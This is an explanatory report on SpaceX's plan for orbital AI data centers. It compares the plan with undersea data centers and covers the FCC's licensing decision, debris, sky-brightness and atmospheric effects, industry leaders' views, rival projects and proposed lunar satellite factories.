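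The Shanghai project cost $223 million. If that covers all 24 megawatts, it comes to about $9 million per megawatt, less than the $12.3 million industry benchmark that SpaceX cited for data centers on land. However, building in China is generally cheaper, so this does not show that building undersea costs less than building on land there. HiCloud is also counting on government support to expand. The Chinese sites show that a company can expand undersea computing well beyond one cylinder, but they do not yet show that it can compete without that support.

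An American company, DeepGreen Holdings, also wants to try. TechSpot's *Underwater data centers are heading for waters that endangered whales call home* (2026) reported that the company had asked the US energy regulator for a preliminary permit for two undersea projects. Such a permit reserves a site for study but does not allow construction.

### Easy cooling or free power

Microsoft put servers undersea mainly to cool them, while SpaceX wants to put them in orbit mainly for power. In the 2015 trial of Microsoft's Project Natick, cooling and other overheads added only 7% to the electricity the servers used. In a traditional data center, cooling alone adds 33% to 67%. But the best operators on land had already closed most of that gap. Google, for example, reports an average overhead of about 10%.

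At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, seawater cooling would save $0.9 million to $2.1 million per megawatt over five years compared with a traditional data center, but only about $100,000 compared with one of Google's. A satellite in near-constant sunlight saves the full $3.5 million per megawatt that the computers' own electricity would cost over the same period. Microsoft therefore gave up a smaller benefit than SpaceX is seeking, which weakens the comparison.

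Natick can't be used to judge cooling in orbit, where there is no water to carry the heat away. We also learn little from it about escaping a power shortage, because it ran on a cable from the local grid. Forethought called the cost of energy the main argument for orbital data centers, and Microsoft did not test that argument under the sea.

The Shanghai site comes closer to testing it, since a wind farm was meant to supply 97% of the site's electricity. But if the site works well, it will compete with orbital data centers by giving AI companies another way to get power without waiting for the grid or launching satellites.

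Like SpaceX, Microsoft promised speed. It aimed to have an undersea module running within 90 days of deciding to build it and reported meeting that goal, but the speed was not enough to win customers. SpaceX has since brought part of Colossus II, a far larger data center on land, into operation just as quickly.

### Machines that nobody touches

Natick's reliability is its most encouraging result for SpaceX. Technicians can't reach a computer in orbit, but Natick's servers failed less often without them. If a satellite's 72 GPUs failed as rarely as Natick's servers, it would lose about one GPU over five years, compared with about ten at the 3% yearly failure rate used earlier as an example.

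Some of the likely causes of Natick's result would carry over to orbit, since a satellite has no people on board and no damp air to corrode its parts. But Natick used ordinary cloud servers, which run cooler than racks of AI chips, and they did not have to survive a rocket launch or years of radiation. One of the two GPUs on Starcloud's test satellite failed during launch. Natick therefore shows that servers can run reliably without technicians, but not whether they can withstand the hazards of space. The result also gives SpaceX no advantage over a rival that seals its servers in nitrogen on land.

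The critics overstated how permanent Natick's design was. Microsoft planned to leave failed servers switched off, lift the whole cylinder after about five years, load it with new computers and sink it again. Each cylinder was supposed to last at least 20 years, long enough for four sets of computers. Raising Northern Isles took a full day and required a barge and unusually calm seas. The critics are right that orbit is worse on this point, because SpaceX has no plan to retrieve and refit AI1, which would burn up along with its chips at the end of its life.

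Transport is also a disadvantage for SpaceX. Launching two AI1 satellites, enough to match Northern Isles' power, would cost about $4.8 million at Falcon Heavy's price, or about $630,000 at the price SpaceX hopes to reach with Starship. SpaceX has already cut launch prices sharply, whereas barges are an old technology that was never going to become much cheaper. But the larger obstacle is the cost of building satellites, and there is no evidence about that from Natick.

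The two anonymous sources described slow upgrades as a serious handicap, since AI chips improve every year and a sealed module might stay in place for five to seven years. This objection is weaker for a large fleet than for a single module. If SpaceX replaced a fifth of its satellites each year, their chips would be two and a half years old on average, the same as in a ground data center that replaced its chips at that rate. Replacing chips early would still be easier on the ground.

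### Scale and customers

Microsoft never found out whether mass production would make undersea data centers cheap, because it built only one full-size module and relied on outside firms to make and install it. SpaceX already builds and launches thousands of satellites a year, and it has the money that Natick lacked and a chief executive whom other shareholders cannot remove. SpaceX is therefore much more likely than Microsoft was to reach a large scale, but it could also lose far more money trying.

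Demand for AI computing is much stronger than it was during Natick's trials, and SpaceX could use its satellites for Grok even if no outside customer wanted them. But Microsoft could have run its own computing on the seabed too. According to Brock, it had given up on the idea by early 2024, more than a year after ChatGPT set off a rush for AI computers. Microsoft needed a lot of new capacity then and chose to build it on land.

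The part of the comparison that should worry SpaceX most is that customers have little reason to care where their computing happens. They will rent a satellite only if it is cheaper or available sooner.

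## What have regulators allowed, and what are the effects on orbit, sky and air?

The FCC decides which companies may use which radio frequencies in the United States. It also requires satellite operators to explain how they will avoid collisions and dispose of dead satellites. The FAA licenses launches and reentries. No US agency has general authority over how bright satellites look or what they leave in the upper atmosphere.

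Starmind's satellites would use radio only if their lasers failed. SpaceX told the FCC that normally no satellites would be transmitting by radio. The FCC has therefore licensed up to a million satellites on the basis of an emergency radio, which lets operators check on a satellite, track it and send it commands.

### From application to license

After SpaceX applied in January, the FCC set March 6 as the deadline for objections.

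In its *Waiver Requests*, SpaceX asked to skip the "processing round", in which the FCC considers rival applications for the same frequencies together. It also asked to be excused from the FCC's deployment deadlines and from posting a bond, which at the time started at $1 million and rose to $5 million. These rules exist to stop companies from holding frequencies that others could use. SpaceX argued that they made no sense for a system that would neither interfere with other operators nor claim protection from them.

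The FCC rewrote its satellite rules in July. It adopted clearer tests for when an application serves the public interest, required operators to share data on where their satellites are, and dropped the bond requirement for systems licensed outside a processing round. The FCC's Space Bureau, a staff office, approved Starmind on November 25 in a 14-page order, according to Boucher (2026), in *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*.

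The FCC had been more cautious about Starlink. In January, it raised the limit on second-generation Starlink satellites to 15,000 and put off a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request. Starlink serves its customers by radio and can interfere with other networks, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Deadlines, no bond and a line at 600 kilometers

| Date | Satellites required by the license | Required under the old rules |
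|---|---|---|
| November 2032 | None | 500,000 |
| November 2033 | 1 | 500,000 |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| November 2040 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The license dates come from Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026). They follow the intervals that members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for radio frequencies, adopted for large constellations in 2019. A satellite counts only once it reaches its assigned orbit and works there, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

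One successful test satellite would meet the 2033 deadline, and SpaceX hopes to launch one in 2027. The 2035 deadline is much harder to meet. To keep 100,000 satellites in orbit, each lasting five years, SpaceX would have to launch 20,000 a year on about 340 Starship flights. Under the old rules, the FCC reduced a late operator's license to the number of satellites it had working. If the FCC treats Starmind the same way, SpaceX could keep its working satellites even if it missed the deadline.

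The missing bond matters little because even $5 million is less than the $18.5 million one Starship flight would cost at SpaceX's target price. SpaceX gained much more from the later deadlines.

The most important condition concerns debris. The FCC licensed six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers but accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for the two below 600 kilometers. SpaceX cannot use the other four, which start at 686 kilometers or higher, until it files a final debris plan and asks the FCC to modify the license. Nearly all the satellites in SpaceX's layout would fly above 600 kilometers (Canales, 2026, *Starmind: licensed, not proven*), so for now SpaceX can deploy only a small part of the constellation.

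Boucher noted that even those first satellites would fly just below Canadian satellites. Canada's three RADARSAT radar satellites, for example, follow the line between day and night at about 600 kilometers. SpaceX wants this kind of orbit for constant sunlight.

SpaceX must also accept interference on its backup frequencies, 18.8–19.3 gigahertz for signals to the ground and 28.6–29.1 gigahertz for signals to the satellites. SpaceX would use these frequencies only after something had gone wrong, so another operator's signal could drown out a command to a satellite in trouble. SpaceX warned the FCC that restrictions beyond the normal rules could cause it to lose satellites.

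### The objections

The FCC denied three petitions to reject the application, from Amazon's Kuiper Systems, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society (AAS).

Kuiper, which is building the rival internet constellation now called Amazon Leo, argued that the plan was too speculative and lacked detail. According to Canales, who once worked at Viasat, the FCC replied that it was not its role to judge the commercial viability of orbital data centers. That is reasonable for a radio regulator, because Starmind's failure as a business would cost SpaceX's investors money without taking frequencies from any other operator.

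However, the FCC did consider the plan's benefits. *SpaceX "Starmind" Constellation* (David, 2026) quotes its finding that the license "advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence". SpaceX can deliver that benefit only if the satellites work, and the FCC did not examine whether they will. The license therefore gives investors no more assurance than the SEC's clearance of the prospectus does.

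Viasat, a satellite internet company, has fought Starlink's growth at the FCC for years, partly over collisions and pollution. Viasat and Amazon both compete with SpaceX, so they have a commercial reason to slow it down. The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the safe use of space and does not sell satellite service, raised similar concerns. It asked the FCC to deny or defer every waiver until SpaceX supplied more technical detail. It considered even 100,000 satellites a material increase and warned that other countries would treat the decision as a precedent.

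After the decision, the AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed". It wants the FCC to protect astronomy because no other licensing agency can. Smith reported that the FCC considered effects on astronomy and the environment outside its jurisdiction.

The environmental dispute is over the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their major decisions. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX opposed a review, arguing that the law does not cover operations in space. It also said it was working with NASA on debris and disposal. An opponent calling itself CSE replied that the rockets would launch from the US and leave soot in the air above it, so the FCC had to consider launches and satellites together.

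The FCC did no environmental review, and recent rulings suggest that a court would uphold that decision. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected a similar environmental challenge to the FCC's approval of second-generation Starlink satellites. In 2025, the Supreme Court held that an agency does not have to study the effects of separate projects that it does not regulate. The FAA reviews launches site by site, so no agency has had to assess the combined effects of a million satellites.

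Opponents have 30 days, until late December, to ask the FCC's commissioners to overturn the staff decision. They must do this before they can go to court.

Besides the debris plan, SpaceX needs FAA licenses for most of the launches before it can build the full constellation, and it must coordinate its backup frequencies with federal agencies that use the same bands. When it applied to the FCC, it had not yet sent the system's details to the ITU. The ITU's process determines which countries' systems have priority if their signals conflict, but the ITU cannot stop a launch.

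### More than one maneuver a second

A million satellites would be about 90 times the roughly 11,000 Starlink satellites now in orbit. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceX Seeks FCC Approval For One Million Satellites in Space* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency counted 16,910 satellites of all kinds early this year, and a million would be about 60 times that number.

SpaceX reported that its Starlink satellites made 144,404 avoidance maneuvers in the six months to May 2025. It had about 7,000 satellites at the time, so the rate was about 41 maneuvers per satellite per year. At that rate, a million satellites would make 41 million maneuvers a year, more than one every second. Software plans these maneuvers, so the number alone is not an obstacle, but each one changes a satellite's path, and other operators have to keep up with the changes.

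The number would also depend on how much risk SpaceX accepts. In its application's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, SpaceX promised to move a satellite whenever the chance of a collision exceeded one in 100,000. That threshold is ten times stricter than the usual standard, but about 30 times looser than the three in ten million SpaceX has used for Starlink. SpaceX aims to reduce the risk to one in a million or less with each maneuver. If 41 million encounters a year each carried a risk of one in a million, there would be about 41 collisions a year.

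That estimate is very rough. SpaceX can arrange its own satellites so their paths rarely cross, and most apparent risks disappear as tracking improves. But each satellite has more encounters as orbits fill up.

The FCC sets its safety limits for each satellite, and even small risks add up across a million:

| Risk over one satellite's life | Limit | A million satellites at the limit |
|---|---|---|
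| Collision with an object larger than 10 centimeters | Less than 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 satellites hit |
| Damage from small debris that prevents disposal | Less than 1 in 100 | 10,000 satellites stranded |

SpaceX expects to stay below both limits. For collisions with large objects, the FCC also lets an operator assume zero risk while a satellite can maneuver. That assumption depends on the satellites' engines, software and communications working. *An Orbital House of Cards* (Thiele et al., 2025) estimates that if satellites lost the ability to maneuver, for example in a severe solar storm, a serious collision would be likely within days, compared with months in 2018, before Starlink.

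SpaceX told the FCC that it had operated more than 10,000 satellites over seven years with only one event that produced debris, at low speed. But most of those satellites flew below 600 kilometers, where the thin upper atmosphere slows dead satellites until they fall. According to NASA, debris below 600 kilometers usually falls within several years, but above 1,000 kilometers it can stay up for a thousand years or more.

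Two of the worst debris events happened at altitudes within the four upper bands. In 2007, China destroyed one of its own satellites at about 860 kilometers and created more than 3,000 trackable fragments. Two years later, an American and a Russian satellite collided at about 790 kilometers and created about 2,000 more. Many of those fragments are still in orbit, so SpaceX would add satellites to an already dangerous region.

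### Where to put 200,000 dead satellites a year

The FCC normally requires a satellite in low orbit to burn up in the atmosphere within five years of finishing its work. SpaceX wants to dispose of some satellites that way, but raise others into storage orbits above 2,000 kilometers or send them into orbit around the Sun. The FCC deferred its decision on storage and solar orbits, and SpaceX must justify them before launching any satellite meant to use one.

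From 1,000 kilometers, a satellite needs about as much fuel to climb above 2,000 kilometers as to come down, since each requires a speed change of roughly 0.4 kilometers per second. Escaping into orbit around the Sun with a low-thrust electric engine requires a change of about 7 kilometers per second. With thrusters as efficient as Starlink's, propellant for that escape would make up about a quarter of the satellite's starting mass. SpaceX is trying to make AI1 very light, so it is unlikely to dispose of many satellites this way.

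Storage orbits are more practical, but the satellites would stay there for centuries. SpaceX promised to choose orbits from which a dead satellite would take more than 200 years to sink back to 2,000 kilometers, with less than a 1% chance of a collision in the first 100 years. A full constellation would retire 200,000 satellites a year. If SpaceX stored them all and only just met its promise, about 2,000 of each year's satellites would be hit within a century, because they couldn't maneuver to avoid collisions.

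### More satellites, less sky

A satellite is visible at night when it is in sunlight and the ground below is dark. The higher it flies, the longer after sunset it stays lit, and Starmind's orbits would keep most satellites in sunlight nearly all the time. On average, about 5% of a constellation orbiting between 600 and 1,000 kilometers is above the horizon at a given place, or 50,000 of a million satellites. Starmind's satellites would cluster near the line between day and night, so observers in most places would see the most around dawn and dusk, while those in the tropics would see few at midnight.

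The number of satellites people could see without a telescope depends on how bright they are, which nobody can measure until one flies. BlueWalker 3, a test satellite with a 64-square-meter antenna, was at times as bright as some of the brightest stars. AI1 has about 600 square meters of solar panels, but they face the Sun, so an observer on the dark side of the Earth would mostly see their edges or unlit backs. That should make the satellite look dimmer, although its body and radiators can also reflect light.

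SpaceX has made Starlink satellites dimmer by using dark paint, adding film that reflects sunlight away from the ground, and turning the solar panels. Paint and film could work on AI1 too, but turning its panels away from the Sun would cut power to the chips.

Telescopes can detect satellites far too faint for the eye to see. *Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy* (Borlaff, Marcum and Howell, 2025) simulated about 560,000 satellites, the number that companies had proposed by then. In the simulation, satellites left trails in more than a third of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and in over 96% of those from three other space telescopes with wider fields of view. Starmind alone could have nearly twice as many satellites, and almost all would fly above Hubble.

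Astronomers can remove a satellite's trail from an image, but they lose whatever was behind it. Surveys for near-Earth asteroids are especially vulnerable because they have to search near the Sun at dawn and dusk, when satellites are brightest.

GeekRadar also reported the AAS's concern about heat. A radiator at 67°C, about the temperature AI1 would need under its average load, glows most strongly at a wavelength of 8.5 micrometers, which is within a range that ground-based infrared telescopes observe. Paint that darkens a satellite in visible light does not remove this glow, because the radiator has to emit heat to cool the chips.

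### Metal and soot in the upper atmosphere

A satellite that burns up leaves its metal behind as vapor and fine particles. Murphy and colleagues (2023) sampled the stratosphere from research aircraft and found aluminum and other spacecraft metals in about 10% of the larger sulfuric acid particles. The pollution was already measurable when Starlink had only a few thousand satellites.

If SpaceX burned up 200,000 AI1 satellites a year, about 340,000 tons of spacecraft would enter the atmosphere annually. By common estimates, that is nearly 30 times the mass of the meteoroids and space dust that arrive naturally, and the spacecraft would contain a much larger proportion of aluminum. Ferreira and colleagues (2024) calculated that a 250-kilogram satellite produces about 30 kilograms of aluminum oxide particles, which can speed up the reactions that destroy ozone. At that ratio, Starmind would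 produce about 40,000 tons of aluminum oxide a year.

Maloney and colleagues (2025) simulated a quarter of that amount, 10,000 tons a year. In their model, it warmed parts of the middle and upper atmosphere by up to 1.5°C and changed the winds around the South Pole. The effect of 40,000 tons might not be exactly four times as large, and scientists still know little about the particles' size and behavior. But 40,000 tons a year is well above what they have so far treated as a high estimate.

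Soot from launches is harder to estimate. Rockets release it directly into the stratosphere, where it absorbs sunlight and can stay for years because no rain washes it out. In a 2022 study, Maloney and colleagues found that 10,000 tons of rocket soot a year, about ten times the recent level, would warm parts of the stratosphere by 0.5°C to 2°C and thin the ozone layer.

Replacing satellites to maintain the constellation would take about nine Starship flights a day, far more than the "nearly daily launches" in CSE's filing. Each flight would burn roughly 5,000 tons of methane and oxygen. Methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene in Falcon 9, but how much soot Starship's engines make at high altitude is uncertain. If they produced just one gram of soot per kilogram of propellant, and burned half the propellant in the stratosphere or above, the replacement flights would leave about 8,500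 tons of soot there a year, close to the amount in the 2022 study.

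## Which technology leaders back space data centers, and which doubt them?

Most technology executives who have spoken about AI data centers in orbit expect them to make sense eventually, but they disagree about when. Musk expects orbit to become the cheapest place to run AI before 2030, while most others, including people building rival systems, talk about the mid-2030s or later. Nearly all of these executives work at companies that sell rockets, chips or computing.

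| Who | Position | Date of statement | Business interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | Orbit will be cheapest in two or three years | January and March 2026 | Owns the rockets and would own the satellites |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | Orbit will be a normal place for data centers in about a decade | November 2025 | Sells cloud computing, makes AI chips and invested in SpaceX in 2015 |
| Jeff Bezos, Blue Origin | Orbit will beat the ground on cost within a couple of decades | October 2025 | Owns a rocket company and a large part of Amazon |
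| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | The economics are "poor today" but will improve | February 2026 | Sells chips for the ground and for orbit |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Orbit will not matter at scale this decade | February 2026 | Rents data centers on the ground and competes with Grok |
| Matt Garman, Amazon Web Services | A million satellites are "pretty far" off | February 2026 | Sells computing on the ground |
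| Karen Howard, US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Truly large orbital data centers will come in the mid-2030s | November 2026 | None; the GAO advises Congress |

Musk shortened his forecast by about two years in the winter of 2025–26. At a US-Saudi investment forum in November 2025, he said he expected solar-powered satellites to be the cheapest way to run AI within five years, Tom's Hardware reported. By January he said two years, maybe three. Starship did not fly between the two statements, so a successful test cannot explain the change. Within days of the January forecast, SpaceX applied for its million satellites and agreed to buy xAI. IBM quoted him giving two or three years again in March, which made the deadline a couple of months later. BGR's *Why Don't We Put AI Data Centers In Space?* noted that his prediction probably reflects SpaceX's interests.

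Bezos predicted at a technology conference in Turin that giant training clusters would move to orbit because sunlight there is constant and there is no weather. Training is the harder kind of work to do on satellites, which may be one reason his timetable is so long.

A few days after SpaceX applied to the FCC, Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said there were not enough rockets for a million satellites and that launching heavy server racks cost too much. His view is compatible with that of Bezos, Amazon's executive chair, because Garman was describing current launch costs and Bezos was looking up to 20 years ahead. The best indication of Microsoft's view is its decision to keep building data centers on land after Natick, its underwater data center project, although that was a choice between land and the seabed.

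### "Ridiculous", for now

Altman made the most quoted objection in February 2026, during a live interview with the Indian Express in New Delhi. He said the idea was currently "ridiculous", and the audience laughed, according to Briefly's *Sam Altman says Elon Musk's idea of putting data centers in space*. He cited launch costs and the difficulty of fixing a broken chip in orbit. But he also said "It will make sense someday," according to Fox Business' *Altman calls Musk's space data center plans 'ridiculous'*.

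Altman has a commercial reason to play down the plan, since OpenAI has committed enormous sums to data centers on the ground, and he and Musk have fought in court. But the Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that he had explored a deal with the rocket company Stoke Space, partly with orbital computing in mind. That makes it hard to read his February remark as a rejection of the whole idea.

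The research firm Gartner gave the harshest verdict. According to IBM, Gartner called the excitement "peak insanity" and a bubble in a report. Gartner analyst Bill Ray called orbital data centers a waste of time and money in an article reposted by longform.social. Gartner sells advice to companies that buy computing, so it has less at stake than a rocket company or a cloud provider, though striking opinions also bring it attention.

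Howard's estimate is more useful because she specified the milestone it was for. In *Data centers in space* (Giella, 2026), she expected orbital data centers large enough to replace big ones on the ground to launch in the mid-2030s. Engineers would first have to provide enough power, cooling and data transfer without making the satellites too large or heavy. According to the article, this would also take large federal investment in infrastructure. SpaceX may be able to move faster than that implies, since it raised $86 billion from investors in June and is not waiting for a government program.

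Engineers outside the large companies tend to distinguish between training and inference in orbit. Van Berkel, for example, was much more hopeful about inference. Few of the executives draw this distinction in public.

### How Nvidia went from a dream to a product

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang sat beside Musk at a November 2025 forum and called space data centers a dream, which Tom's Hardware took to mean that they were not yet practical. When an analyst asked about them on Nvidia's February 2026 earnings call, Huang said the economics were poor but would improve (Shaikh, 2026, *Jensen Huang Thinks Orbital Datacenters Have Poor Economics Right Now*). He said that orbit had plenty of energy and room, but no airflow to carry heat away from the chips. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the latest tech CEO to cheer the potential* treated the same answer as an endorsement because he also predicted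 "very interesting applications" for AI in space.

Three weeks later, at Nvidia's conference in San Jose, Huang announced that space computing "has arrived". Nvidia presented the Vera Rubin Space-1 Module, a computer for satellites that it said would have 25 times the AI performance of an H100 in orbit. The Jerusalem Post reported that Huang still described cooling as a problem to solve. In August, Nvidia put $25 million into Starcloud and named SpaceX as a partner for a full rack in orbit. On December 1, it announced Kyber Galaxy, the compact version of that rack.

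Nvidia's products have changed more than Huang's argument. He said in February that orbital computing was too expensive at the time, and Nvidia can make money selling computers for satellites even if that remains true. His doubts deserve some weight because he was talking down a market in which his company would be a main supplier.

Nvidia's commitments are narrow. On its product page, Nvidia says it provides the computers while its partners provide the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launches. SpaceX therefore has to solve the cooling problem that Huang identified, although the two companies are designing the computer together. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 24 that the first Starmind satellite would use an adapted Vera Rubin system, but gave no number of computers, price or launch date. The small print says the announcement is not "a commitment, promise, or legal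 obligation", so nobody can hold Nvidia to a delivery date. The same wording covers the ground computers in the announcement, so it does not suggest special doubts about orbit.

Musk posted the same day that the system would go to orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, attributed the date to Nvidia as well. *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) also gives 2027 for the launch.

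SpaceX has made a broad promise in return. Starlust's *SpaceX and Nvidia join hands for the orbital launch* quoted Musk telling investors on August 4 that SpaceX had decided to build "exclusively on Nvidia". That seems to conflict with Terafab, the chip project that SpaceX hopes will supply its later satellites. But Musk was explaining a buying decision, which he can reverse, and SpaceX will need Nvidia's chips until Terafab produces its own.

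Nvidia also has other customers in space, so its space business could grow even if nobody launches a large fleet of data centers. It plans a smaller version of Kyber Galaxy with the performance of a four-GPU system, and it already sells much smaller computers for Earth-observation satellites.

### What the rivals have built

SpaceX's rivals have filed plans for well over 100,000 satellites, but have launched only small computers.

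| Project | In orbit | Planned size | Next step or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud, United States | One 60-kilogram test satellite | Up to 88,000 satellites | FCC application filed in February 2026 |
| Project Suncatcher, Google | None | No fixed number | Two test satellites, planned for early 2027 |
| Project Sunrise, Blue Origin | None | More than 50,000 satellites | FCC application filed in March 2026 |
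| Axiom Space, United States | First small data centers, launched in 2026 | Growth from kilowatts to megawatts | Further launches |
| Three-Body constellation, China | First 12 satellites, launched in May 2025 | 2,800 satellites | Further launches |

In *Nvidia launches major space computing plan as Huang testifies to Congress* (Giella, 2026), Newsweek called SpaceX's November license the first US authorization for a constellation of orbital data centers. Starcloud and Blue Origin, which applied within two months of SpaceX, were therefore still waiting for approval then.

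Starcloud is the most committed of the startups because it has no other business. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast *Greetings, Earthlings* that space would become the main location for AI computing within a decade. He became convinced after seeing how SpaceX mass-produces rockets at Starbase. He told O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, that data centers in orbit don't evaporate fresh water for cooling, though those on the ground can also avoid this by using closed-loop cooling.

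Investors have put about $450 million into Starcloud, including $250 million in August at a valuation of $2.3 billion. That is a lot for a company with 35 employees, but far less than its plan would require. Launching all 88,000 satellites would cost $132 billion, nearly 300 times what Starcloud has raised, if each matched the three-ton design Johnston described in March and launches cost the $500 per kilogram he hopes for. SpaceX spends $450 million on its AI business about every two and a half days, nearly all of it on the ground.

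Starcloud also depends on SpaceX, its largest competitor, which launched Starcloud's first satellite and has agreed to supply laser links for the next 25. If Starship becomes cheap enough for launching orbital data centers, SpaceX will decide how much rivals pay to fly on it, unless Blue Origin or another company can match its price.

Google has the resources to build a constellation but has so far committed only to a test. Pichai described sending up tiny racks of machines and scaling up from there, and Google's partner Planet, an Earth-imaging company, is to build the two test satellites. Particle.news' *Altman Rejects Orbital Data Centers This Decade as SpaceX Advances Plans* described the project as a start to placing computing platforms in orbit in 2027. The satellites are meant to test Google's AI chips and the laser links between satellites, so a successful launch would not show that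 computing is cheaper in orbit than on the ground.

Blue Origin is planning two constellations that people sometimes confuse. TeraWave, announced in January 2026, would have about 5,400 satellites that carry data for large customers, including data centers on the ground. Project Sunrise would put computers in orbit. Blue Origin would launch on its own large rocket, New Glenn, which gives it an advantage over Starcloud, but SpaceX launches far more often.

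China's timetable is the closest to Musk's. In January 2026, the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, the country's main space contractor, set a goal of building gigawatt-scale computing in space within five years. The 12 Three-Body satellites, from the research institute Zhejiang Lab and the company ADA Space, process data in orbit with far less power than a rack of Nvidia chips. Chinese organizations have also notified the ITU of constellations totaling nearly 200,000 satellites. These notices mainly reserve a place in the queue for radio frequencies, though some accounts count the satellites as data centers. The state can pay for strategic projects that would lose money as businesses, so China may build some orbital computing even if Altman and Garman are right about the cost.

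### Who has ordered computing in orbit?

Among SpaceX's large customers, Anthropic has shown the clearest interest in space data centers. In May 2026, when it announced its first agreement to rent SpaceX's ground computers, it said it was also interested in working with SpaceX on multiple gigawatts of computing in orbit. Two gigawatts would take about 17,000 AI1 satellites, which would use roughly two years of the 145 annual Starship launches that SpaceX has approved or in progress.

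Anthropic's interest is weak evidence of demand for orbital data centers. Expressing it cost the company nothing, and Anthropic badly needed the ground capacity in the same deal. Its main lease runs only until May 2029, and even Musk does not expect significant scale in orbit before 2028, so the current contracts could end before SpaceX has much orbital capacity to rent out.

Google's contract covers GPUs on the ground and ends in June 2029. Musk has said Google wants more computing from SpaceX, but he did not mention orbit. Google is also developing its own satellites. As of early December 2026, neither Google nor Anthropic had announced a binding order for capacity in orbit.

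Smaller companies have gone somewhat further with Starcloud. Capella Space already uses Starcloud's test satellite to process radar images. Crusoe, an AI cloud company, agreed in October 2025 to put its service on a Starcloud satellite planned for late 2026 and to offer limited GPU capacity from early 2027. If that happens, customers could rent a GPU in orbit before the first Starmind satellite is due to fly.

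SpaceX could fill its first satellites with Grok workloads, so it does not need outside orders to begin. It would need them for a large constellation, because lenders and shareholders will want to know who will pay for the computers.

### Date, scale and price

Much of the public disagreement comes from speakers using different dates and definitions. Altman says orbital data centers won't matter "at scale" before 2030, Howard expects large systems in the mid-2030s, and Pichai expects orbital data centers to be normal by about then. All three could be right. Musk could even fulfill his August promise of "significant scale in 2028" without proving Altman wrong, depending on how each defines scale. If SpaceX used all 145 launches a year for AI1 satellites throughout 2029 and 2030, it would have about two gigawatts in orbit. That would be a big business for SpaceX but only about 2% of the world's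 roughly 100 gigawatts of data-center capacity in 2025.

Musk and the others disagree mainly about cost. Under his March forecast, orbit could be the cheapest place for AI by about March 2029, which would give companies a reason to stop building data centers on the ground. Google's researchers thought launch prices might fall by the mid-2030s to the $200 per kilogram they needed, and Johnston has said $500 would be enough for Starcloud. Altman and Garman based their objections on what launches cost in February.

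Starship has since reached orbit, delivered satellites and returned to its launch tower. This weakens Garman's point about the shortage of rockets, but SpaceX has not yet reused a ship or published its cost per flight.

The executives have said much less about the price of the satellites, which could keep orbital computing expensive and make Musk miss his date even if launches become very cheap. At today's estimated prices for space solar panels, AI1's array alone would cost more than the electricity and building it replaces.

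## Why does Musk want to build AI satellites on the Moon?

Musk wants to build AI satellites on the Moon because he thinks SpaceX will eventually need far more of them than it can launch from Earth. In his February 2 memo on the xAI merger, quoted by Universe Today, he predicted that lunar factories and an electromagnetic launcher could send 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space every year. By comparison, the world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average.

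Musk explained his reasoning more fully at a meeting with xAI's staff, which Newser's *Musk Says He Plans to Build Factories on the Moon* (2026) dates to February 10. The Space Review's *Musk's Moon mania* reports that he said launches from Earth could add 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing a year and might eventually reach one terawatt. To go beyond that, he said, "you have to go to the Moon."

SpaceX was less ambitious in its June prospectus, where it linked a lunar base to "terawatt-scale annual AI compute growth". Musk thought rockets from Earth might reach about that rate. At SpaceX's goal of 100 kilowatts per ton, adding a terawatt a year would require 10 million tons of satellites, the most Musk expects Starship ever to launch in a year. His 1,000 terawatts would require 10 billion tons a year, about five times the world's annual steel production.

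Musk has a personal reason to build on the Moon, since part of his pay depends on off-Earth data centers that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute a year. Satellites with that much power would weigh a billion tons, and launching them from Earth on Starship would take a century, even at 10 million tons a year.

### The factory

SpaceX plans to land cargo on the Moon with Starship and build a base that can mine, refine metals, and make solar power equipment, water and fuel. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) lists aluminum, titanium and silicon among the raw materials SpaceX wants from the regolith, the layer of dust and broken rock that covers the Moon. Factories would use these materials to build satellites, with chips and other light parts coming from Earth. An electromagnetic launcher called a mass driver would then send the satellites into space.

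On SpaceX's August 4 earnings call, Musk named solar panels and radiators as products to make on the Moon (Wall, 2026, *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon*). These are sensible choices because they are large and much simpler than chips. Robots would do much of the work. Musk acknowledged to investors that the plan "sounds totally nuts."

### Leaving the Moon without a rocket

An object needs a speed of about 2.4 kilometers per second to escape the Moon's gravity, compared with 11.2 from Earth. The energy for each kilogram is half the square of the speed:

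| | Moon | Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Escape speed | 2.4 km/s | 11.2 km/s |
| Energy per kilogram | 2.8 megajoules | 63 megajoules |
| The same energy in electricity | 0.8 kilowatt-hours | 17 kilowatt-hours |

The ratio is about 22. Jaret Matthews, a former SpaceX engineer who runs the lunar rover company Astrolab, told Gerut it was about 20.

The saved energy is worth very little by itself. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 17 kilowatt-hours saved would cost about a dollar, while launching a kilogram on Falcon Heavy costs $1,400. The fuel for one Starship flight costs only about 1% as much as the rocket. Patrick Suermann, a construction professor at Texas A&M University, said in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* that fuel was the most expensive part of a launch, but that is wrong for today's rockets.

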